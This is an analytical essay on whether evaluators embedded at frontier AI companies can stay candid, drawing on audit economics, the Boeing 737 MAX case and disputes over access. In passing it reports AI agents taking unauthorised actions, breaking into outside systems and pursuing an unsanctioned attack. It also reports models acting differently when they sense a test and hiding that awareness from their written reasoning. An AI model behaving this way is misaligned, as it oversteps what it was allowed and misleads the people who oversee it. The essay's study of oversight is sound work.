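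Some of the investigators' criticism improved their access. Their drafts stated that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI twice invited them back to address this. But that complaint was easy to satisfy, and a more complete report also served OpenAI. The invitations are little evidence of how the company would have responded to a finding that its safeguards were careless, since the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope.

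### The British institute's gains and losses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has gained and lost early access for reasons that have less to do with its reports.

- In 2024, after a testing agreement at Bletchley, AISI reported that it had tested a frontier model before its deployment.
- In April 2026 it published an evaluation of a preview version of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, and did so in three of ten attempts.
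- On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.
- At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.
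- On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.
- On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

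The institute's nationality explains the September refusals better than resentment at its critical reports does. In August its testers had caught agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its lab, but OpenAI still let it test Astra. Anthropic at first gave no public reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, but it told the institute that nobody outside the United States had the model, according to a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to the chair of a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes that letter, along with a senior US official's remark to Politico that holding models back in this way "has been our policy with every new frontier model". The Astra test fits this explanation if US officials had already finished with the model.

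In the model, this means p and q fall together. The institute lost the chance to examine important models, but a gentler report would not have gained it access to Mythos 5.1. When a government blocks access because of nationality, the overseer is instead tempted to avoid upsetting that government. Narayan seemed aware of the institute's vulnerability when he said that anyone reliant on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

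The institute also relies on the companies' goodwill. In the same letter, de Zoete wrote that its "trusted relationships" enabled it to test a range of models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. METR's investigators had used nearly the same language in their footnote a few weeks earlier.

### Critics whom the companies let back in

METR's recent record is the best argument that an overseer can stay critical without losing access. By early October, it was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That month, Anthropic gave six METR employees deep access. OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors on 16 November, less than three months after the Hugging Face report. thezvi's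 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* counts this in OpenAI's favour, because the company picked credible partners when it didn't have to pick any.

AISI has also kept publishing unwelcome results. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models, it reported that testers could bypass every model's safeguards, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Developers continued to give it models in 2026. On 23 October, weeks after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI published an analysis of why the older Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during testing.

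Companies have a reason to tolerate criticism, because people will believe an evaluator's good results only if they think it would also have published bad ones. Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic has hired as an evaluator, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful "if people can trust what they report". If the benefit of being believed is large enough, q could match or exceed p, and the evaluator would lose nothing by being candid.

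That motive is strongest when the public is paying attention and the critic is well known. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was recovering from a notorious security failure, and leaving out METR would itself have made news. A small evaluator with no public profile gives a company much less credibility, and few people would notice its absence. METR's return therefore shows that a prominent evaluator can be brought back after a critical report, but it is weak evidence that lesser-known ones would be.

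A company can also renew an overseer's access but limit it. OpenAI took METR back for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. It gave the other three organisations narrow briefs too, so there is no reason to think it was penalising METR for August. But a company that wanted to penalise a critic could reduce the scope, delay the start or shorten the stay. That would be much less embarrassing than a refusal, and outsiders could not easily tell it from ordinary caution about trade secrets.

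### The refusals nobody sees

Outsiders know mostly about the cases where evaluators got access, because evaluators publish reports on those and rarely announce when they are not given it. The UK government has made it harder to check who gets access. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google had given it to Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested". Newspapers revealed the September refusals, but they may have missed earlier ones.

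In an invented example, ten evaluators write harsh reports and companies renew access for seven of them. The other three don't disclose this because they hope to return. An outsider looking for evaluators who suffered for their candour finds only the seven who kept access, and concludes that q, the chance of keeping access after a harsh report, is 1 rather than 0.7. The outsider also misses any evaluator who softened a report to keep access, because that report never looked harsh.

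The published cases show that serious criticism doesn't always end an evaluator's access, but they can't settle how much evaluators lose by being candid. METR's footnote shows that dependence affected at least one team, even though its members were among the best placed to resist it. The most likely pattern is that well-known evaluators publish their main findings but compromise somewhat on wording, while less established evaluators concede more. The prediction about less established evaluators rests on the model and on Anthropic's stricter terms for newcomers, because no such evaluator has yet described the experience publicly.

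Better evidence could come in 2027, when the first agreements at OpenAI expire. A harsh report followed by a renewal on equal or wider terms would be stronger evidence than METR's return, because the public pressure of 2026 may have faded by then. If an agreement lapses after a harsh report, outsiders will need to know which side declined to renew it, and the evaluator may be the only one willing to tell them.

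## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A frontier developer chooses its evaluator, decides whether that evaluator may return, and sometimes pays for the work. The best evidence on how this affects an inspector's honesty comes from Indian factories, where economists stopped companies from choosing and paying their own inspectors and measured the effect.

### The Gujarat experiment

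Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

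Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the existing audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant would cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors presumably reported readings they had not taken.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the trial. The researchers left 240 plants in the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they picked at random:

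1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings. Their staff turned up unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same place.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors had matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

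Near the end of the trial, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, where auditors did not know their readings might be checked. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking too clean.

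| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned and paid the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors still skewed some results, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

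Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants where the researchers had assigned them than at their other plants. This comparison is less certain after allowing for each plant's actual pollution, because the sample is much smaller, but it suggests that the trial did not simply attract honest firms and that a firm's honesty depended on who hired it.

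About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so an honest report posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

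Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor could take higher pay and go on inventing readings. With back-checks alone, plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

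Back-checks and random assignment work together. If an auditor caught lying would lose future work worth L, a one-in-five chance of a check makes a false reading cost the auditor 0.2L on average, so a plant would have to offer more than that to get one. Under random assignment, the plant can no longer offer next year's contract as the reward. In the renewal model, this makes p and q, the chances of future work after a mild report and after a harsh one, equal.

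### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors, and AI evaluation lacks some of the conditions that made the trial work. Two chemists who sample the same drain ten days apart should get similar numbers, so a large and consistent gap points to a dishonest auditor. AI test results are harder to check this way. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. The same input can also produce different outputs, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, so an honest second test may disagree with an honest first one.

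In one respect AI is easier to back-check than a factory, because a saved copy of a model doesn't change from week to week. A second team with the same access could rerun a sample of the first team's tests many times on the same copy, or reread a sample of the same transcripts. Judgements, such as whether a company's monitoring is good enough, would be much harder to back-check.

The Gujarat regulator could also shut down a plant. A US developer that gets a bad evaluation mostly faces embarrassment, so honest evaluators might change its behaviour less than honest auditors changed the plants'. But AI evaluation is a small field where a few well-known organisations have reputations to lose. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in such concentrated markets have better reasons to be accurate even when the companies hire them, though they add that recent American experience suggests reputation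 isn't enough without regulatory oversight. So the bias in AI evaluation is probably smaller than in Gujarat, at least among the famous evaluators, but there is no obvious reason it would be absent.

### Who pays the evaluators now

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have a billion-dollar partnership, so a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the next evaluation contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's large reputation should give it some reason to report problems, but Andersen also had a large reputation to protect.

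METR, by contrast, refuses payment for its assessments. It reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, roughly seven times the US testing centre's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years. METR therefore doesn't need developers' fees, but it still needs developers to choose it as an evaluator.

Donations can also create pressure. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the nonprofit received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took nothing from the companies themselves and has done no paid evaluations, although its policy allows them if it discloses them. Still, 38% of its revenue came from people who work for two of the main developers and whose wealth may well depend on how those developers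 fare. The donors can't dictate how Transluce uses the money, but they could stop giving.

Goodfire's funding raises the opposite worry, that an evaluator might be too harsh. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it might gain from findings that embarrass OpenAI. OpenAI could also dismiss an unwelcome finding as the work of a rival's company, which would weaken the oversight even if Goodfire had been fair.

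### The Forum's letter and the AEF-1 standard

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared. More than 100 people had signed this open letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the companies, and no payment depends on their findings.
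2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only through a time-limited process and for a few purposes, such as protecting trade secrets, privacy or security.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that they are confident would survive such findings.
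5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Accenture's wider business with Anthropic looks incompatible with the letter's rule against other significant business. But the letter would still let a developer choose its evaluator, pay a flat fee and pick someone else next time. Duflo and colleagues say this power to shop around gave auditors in Gujarat one reason to build a reputation for leniency. The signatories recognize this danger and ask for funding that can continue after a bad report, but they don't specify where it should come from.

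AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, dates from December 2025. It bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially. It also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts on a checklist. METR followed it for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce wrote its own policy to be consistent with it. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum. Some of the people who wrote the rules therefore have to follow them, which is common in new professions but is a reason to read the rules closely.

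Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members belong to a single network with overlapping staff and money from effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. For example, a METR board member was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. If he is right, a developer that embeds several of these organisations gets less variety of outlook than one might expect from their number.

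People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In December he published a second post about that document, in which he criticised its treatment of past jobs and job offers, among other things. His objections about ownership and money are as follows:

- AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor of the assessed company from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns. He contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, under which a panel member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.
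- The standard is lax about family, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.
- Donors to evaluators can hold stakes in AI companies without anyone having to disclose them.

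The family example is contrived. An honest founder would arguably disclose such a conflict under a general duty to do so, and a longer checklist wouldn't help much with a dishonest one. The point about competitors is stronger because Goodfire's position shows that such stakes exist. His objection to donors' holdings is probably the most important, since Transluce's figures show how large a share of an evaluator's income can come from developers' employees. Transluce deserves credit for publishing them, but readers shouldn't have to depend on each evaluator's own policy for that information.

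The letter's signatories accept that their list is incomplete and that "far more work will be necessary". More disclosure would help readers decide how much to trust a report, but it would not necessarily make the report more accurate. Everyone involved in the Gujarat audits knew that the plants hired the auditors and that the numbers were bad, but the auditors kept reporting them and the regulator gave their reports little more than a cursory review.

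### Taking the choice away from the company

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would collect money from frontier companies and pay evaluators. They take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which originated after a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association to inspect and insure boilers. Industry money can evidently support serious inspection if no single company controls it. The essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* similarly argues that no evaluator should depend on one funder and that companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

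Paying evaluators from a pool would still leave them a reason to please the developer if the developer chose which one to admit, because they would earn the fee only by being chosen. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers controlled both selection and payment. They raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial did not test a levy on the plants. A levy should work about as well if its size doesn't depend on the findings, though companies that pay for a fund will probably want a say in running it.

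Random assignment is harder to copy for AI because evaluators have different skills. Any certified firm could measure the waste from a textile plant, but a lottery could assign Apollo Research to work that needs Goodfire's skills, or the reverse. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. For AI, the body that runs the pool could define the question, list the organisations able to answer it and draw one of them at random for a fixed term. Even if only one organisation qualified, the developer would no longer make the choice.

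The developer would then have to let in an evaluator it hadn't picked, and would probably refuse unless the law required it. Philanthropic funding needs no law, which is largely why the best-known evaluators rely on it. It can also pay for work that no company would commission. But donors can lose interest, and many of the people most willing to fund AI evaluation got rich from AI. A large, varied group of donors with no stake in the developers would be ideal but is hard to assemble.

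Government funding would remove the donors' interest in the result, but the government can have an interest of its own. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that officials would have little reason to look for a model that secretly favours them. They want Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch to check for such models.

### Licensed verifiers

Several lawmakers want governments to license private bodies to judge AI developers' safeguards. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets," in which governments would set safety standards and license private regulators, and developers would have to pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned it into model legislation.

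Supporters of these independent verification organisations argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules quickly go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition between them should produce better and more current standards.

Legislators have already taken up the idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that allows a state department to approve up to five verifiers in a multiyear pilot. Certification would help a developer in court but would not give it full immunity. California's SB 813 proposed going further by shielding developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited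 private body's standards. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, states that the bill failed, but Gizmodo reported in September that it had become law.

The essay's main criticism is that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. Competition would keep verifiers responsive, as supporters argue, but to whoever chooses them. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

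Gujarat's old system was a licensing scheme. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors sent their reports directly to the regulator, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would report to federal overseers. False reporting was still widespread, so licensing and conflict rules are unlikely to be enough while the developer hires the evaluator.

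A government that revoked bad AI verifiers' licences might do better than the Gujarat regulator, which hardly checked the reports. But it would first have to recognise bad verification, and the usual case for private verifiers is that the government lacks this expertise. In the trial, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks were not allowed to audit the plants in the sample, so they weren't competing for that business. To get round its lack of expertise, a government could similarly pay a separate group of AI specialists, who never work for developers, to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests.

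AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. The developer would still buy a service from a private firm, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay for the resulting damage out of its own capital. That gives it a much better reason to be accurate than a verifier, which collects its fee either way. The incentive is strongest for accidents that are frequent or small enough for an insurer to price and survive. It is weaker for catastrophes that would bankrupt the insurer, because any damage beyond that point costs it nothing. These catastrophes are also the risks for which governments most want someone inside the company.

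## What can a company keep from inspectors who are already inside?

Even an evaluator the company neither chose nor paid would have to learn about it from its people and records. Employees know which systems exist, which training runs went wrong and which colleague is worried about them, while an inspector arrives knowing none of this. Economists call this gap information asymmetry. Working inside the company narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the company still decides much of what the inspector sees.

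### What the company controls

Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed over access soon after Apollo began its four months at the company. In early December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

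Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell where the limit on access lies. Apollo's work has two stages, and its access may widen for the second. But Apollo also has to judge what models have done elsewhere in the company, which a single run can't show, however large. Researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI. If that is even roughly right, an inspector's findings will depend heavily on which part of the company she sees.

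OpenAI also approves the employees whom Apollo may question. It reviews the evaluators whom Transluce sends in, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The review covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen people before giving them access to its models, but it could use the same power to turn away the person most likely to find a problem.

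Inspectors may also depend on the company's tools. Apollo's team works on OpenAI's equipment and has to log formal conversations. Transluce will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies, though it can run some of its own tests. A company that owns an inspector's laptop could see which files she opens and work out what she suspects, although there is no evidence that OpenAI does this. A more ordinary problem is that companies use automated monitors to flag bad behaviour, and an inspector who reads only flagged transcripts will miss whatever the monitors miss.

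The company's choice of words can matter as much as its choice of documents. Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the laws and bills they examined in January 2026, and in two of them the company's own definitions do much of the damage:

1. **Scope.** It is often unclear whether a law covers systems that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act ask developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word.
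2. **Timing.** Between scheduled assessments, the company decides which changes to a system are big enough to report. In one of their examples, a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company has classed each change as immaterial and so has nothing to disclose.
3. **Information.** A power to demand documents helps only regulators who know what to ask for. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), but they would have to know whom to ask. New York's register of developers would identify the companies but not their internal systems.

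Kwon and Casper were writing about regulators outside the company. An inspector inside should do better on the third point because she can overhear things. But she usually has to request a document to see it, and she can't request test results for a system she doesn't know exists.

### The price of silence

An inspector who finds something has to decide whether to report it. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses this choice using a principal, such as a government, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes sees a fact about the agent that the principal can't see. The supervisor can prove the fact or claim to have found nothing, but can't invent evidence. The danger is therefore that the supervisor hides what she found, and the agent may be willing to pay her to do so.

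Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied this to regulators in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, an agency sometimes learns that a firm's costs are lower than the legislature believes. The firm would lose profit if the agency reported this, so it would be willing to share some of that profit with the agency in return for silence.

Let V be what concealment is worth to the firm, and let k be the value to the supervisor of each unit that the firm spends on favours. Usually k is below 1, because the firm has to disguise its favours and a disguised favour is worth less than cash. The firm will spend at most V, so the supervisor can gain at most kV. She will report the fact if honesty is worth at least that much to her:

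H ≥ kV

Suppose concealment is worth 100 to the firm, and favours are worth half as much to the supervisor as the firm spends on them. To prevent a deal, honesty must be worth at least 50 to her. If it is worth only 40, the firm can spend 90 on favours, which are worth 45 to her, and still gain 10.

H, the inspector's incentive to report, can include a bonus, professional pride or the fear of exposure. If an inspector who hides a fact has a one-in-four chance of being exposed and losing 120, the expected loss is 30, and other incentives must make up the remaining 20 of the 50 needed. A government could also lower V, the value to the firm of hiding the fact. In Laffont and Tirole's account, the legislature does this by letting the firm keep less of what it saves, which gives the firm less to hide but also less reason to cut costs. AI regulators would face a similar trade-off. If one bad finding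 can stop a launch worth billions, the developer has a much stronger motive to suppress it than if the finding only leads to a repair.

A company can offer favours other than money, such as a job, an introduction or another year of access. Access is probably the most efficient favour. It takes some of the company's staff time and needs no disguise, and a small evaluator may value it very highly, so k could be well above 1. But kV is still only an upper limit on the temptation, because no court would enforce the bargain and each side has to trust the other to keep it.

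Both papers assume that the supervisor has already seen the fact. If a company can hide it from her at a cost of 10, it has no reason to spend 90 on favours. Rewarding inspectors better for honesty therefore does little on its own, and could even make companies more careful about what they let inspectors see.

### Boeing's employees at the regulator's desk

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying that designs meet safety rules. At Boeing, about 45 FAA staff oversaw the unit of roughly 1,500 people who did this. The Boeing employees knew the company from within, so information should have reached the regulator easily.

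In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that pushed the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated, and its Democratic majority published a report in September 2020 that drew heavily on Boeing's internal documents. Among its findings were these:

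- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.
- In 2013, Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An employee acting for the FAA agreed.
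- In 2017, Boeing learned that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the aircraft. An employee acting for the FAA accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020, and the agency heard about the fault only after the first crash.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to stay silent, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX's pilots needed simulator training. Its representatives also had reason to be nervous, since the company paid their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

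In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees or stop them from talking to the agency. They must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without the pilot's input. The FAA can still delegate work to manufacturers, but the law limits this for new and critical design features. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's changes had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect these employees' salaries and furlough ranking.

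Boeing's representatives saw the important facts but had little incentive to report them. Outside evaluators at an AI company have more incentive because the developer doesn't employ them, but they are much less likely to see such facts.

### Looking inside the model

An inspector can reach the wrong conclusion about a model even when the developer hands it over in good faith. Recent models sometimes behave better when their reasoning indicates that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a serious problem for black-box testing, in which the evaluator sends a model questions and reads its answers. White-box access lets the evaluator examine or alter what happens inside the model.

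Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing group AVERI in May, describes an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send questions could have measured the behaviour but could not have isolated this effect.

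Reading the reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, because a model may not write everything down. When Anthropic examined the internal signals of Mythos Preview, it found signs of evaluation awareness that the model had not written down at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness in the written text. Apollo therefore asks for several kinds of access:

| Access | What an evaluator can do with it |
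|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | See whether the written reasoning mentions a test |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Find tendencies that safety training has suppressed but not removed |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further and test it again |
| Activations, the internal signals as the model computes an answer | Look for deception or test awareness that never appears in the text |
| Steering controls | Turn down the signal for "this is a test" and see whether behaviour changes |

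Apollo also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators would get every kind of access the company's own testers used, unless the company could show that this was unnecessary. The rule is sensible because it stops a company from keeping its best tools to itself. However, a developer that had never examined its model's activations would not have to let outsiders examine them, so the rule gives companies an incentive to investigate less. Apollo does this kind of testing for a living and has an interest in wider access, but its main evidence comes from work that developers did themselves or helped to run.

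Anthropic withholds model architecture even from METR, one of the best-placed evaluators, because it considers the risk of a leak too high. Architecture is a real trade secret, but it also affects how much of its reasoning a model writes down. METR might notice that a model's written reasoning had become less informative without learning which design decision caused this or whether the company had considered an alternative.

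### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say they had warned colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand and control. The most detailed account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI later began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected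 leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

Two of the fired OpenAI employees link their firing to their contacts with evaluators. Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the investigators, says the company told him that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI instead told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access.

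OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. It says all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described "a significant breach of trust". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

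No one outside OpenAI has seen the evidence from its inquiry, so there is no way to tell who is right. A company investigating a leak can fairly object to disappearing messages between its staff and an outsider. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. If so, their former colleagues can't know which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious ones will avoid talking to evaluators at all.

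According to CNBC (2026), Balesni has said that former colleagues worry OpenAI will search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Korbak has described similar fears. Both accounts are second-hand, and both men are in a dispute with OpenAI, which replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. The fear would matter even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because inspectors often learn what to look for from employees, who "tell you what you're missing," as Nightingale's Sydney Von Arx told NPR.

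Inspectors can quickly lose employees as a source of information, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each is equally likely to mention it to an inspector, independently of the others.

| Employees the inspector can talk to | Each mentions it with probability | Chance that the inspector hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20% | 89% |
| Three approved by the company | 20% | 49% |
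| All ten, but frightened | 2% | 18% |
| Three approved, and frightened | 2% | 6% |

Real employees influence one another, so fear could spread faster than this, or one brave person could speak for the rest. But either restriction alone does a lot of damage, and a company could cause the second unintentionally.

### Ways to find what nobody offers

The simplest remedy is for inspectors to choose their own samples. If 1% of transcripts show a serious problem, an inspector who picks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the company picks the 300, the chance could be zero. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned how much selection matters when late transcripts changed their findings. Random sampling only works if the list the inspectors draw from is complete, and the company writes that list. Inspectors can compare it with the company's total computing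 use, where every large training run shows up, and ask about any difference.

Direct access to logs would also let inspectors search without first telling a manager what they are looking for. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of changes to their systems, evaluations and incidents, and that regulators get the underlying test data instead of summaries. This would be expensive for companies and expose more trade secrets. Where inspectors have to ask for data, they can at least make refusals public. Transluce plans to publish what it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI declined to provide and how this affected Transluce's conclusions.

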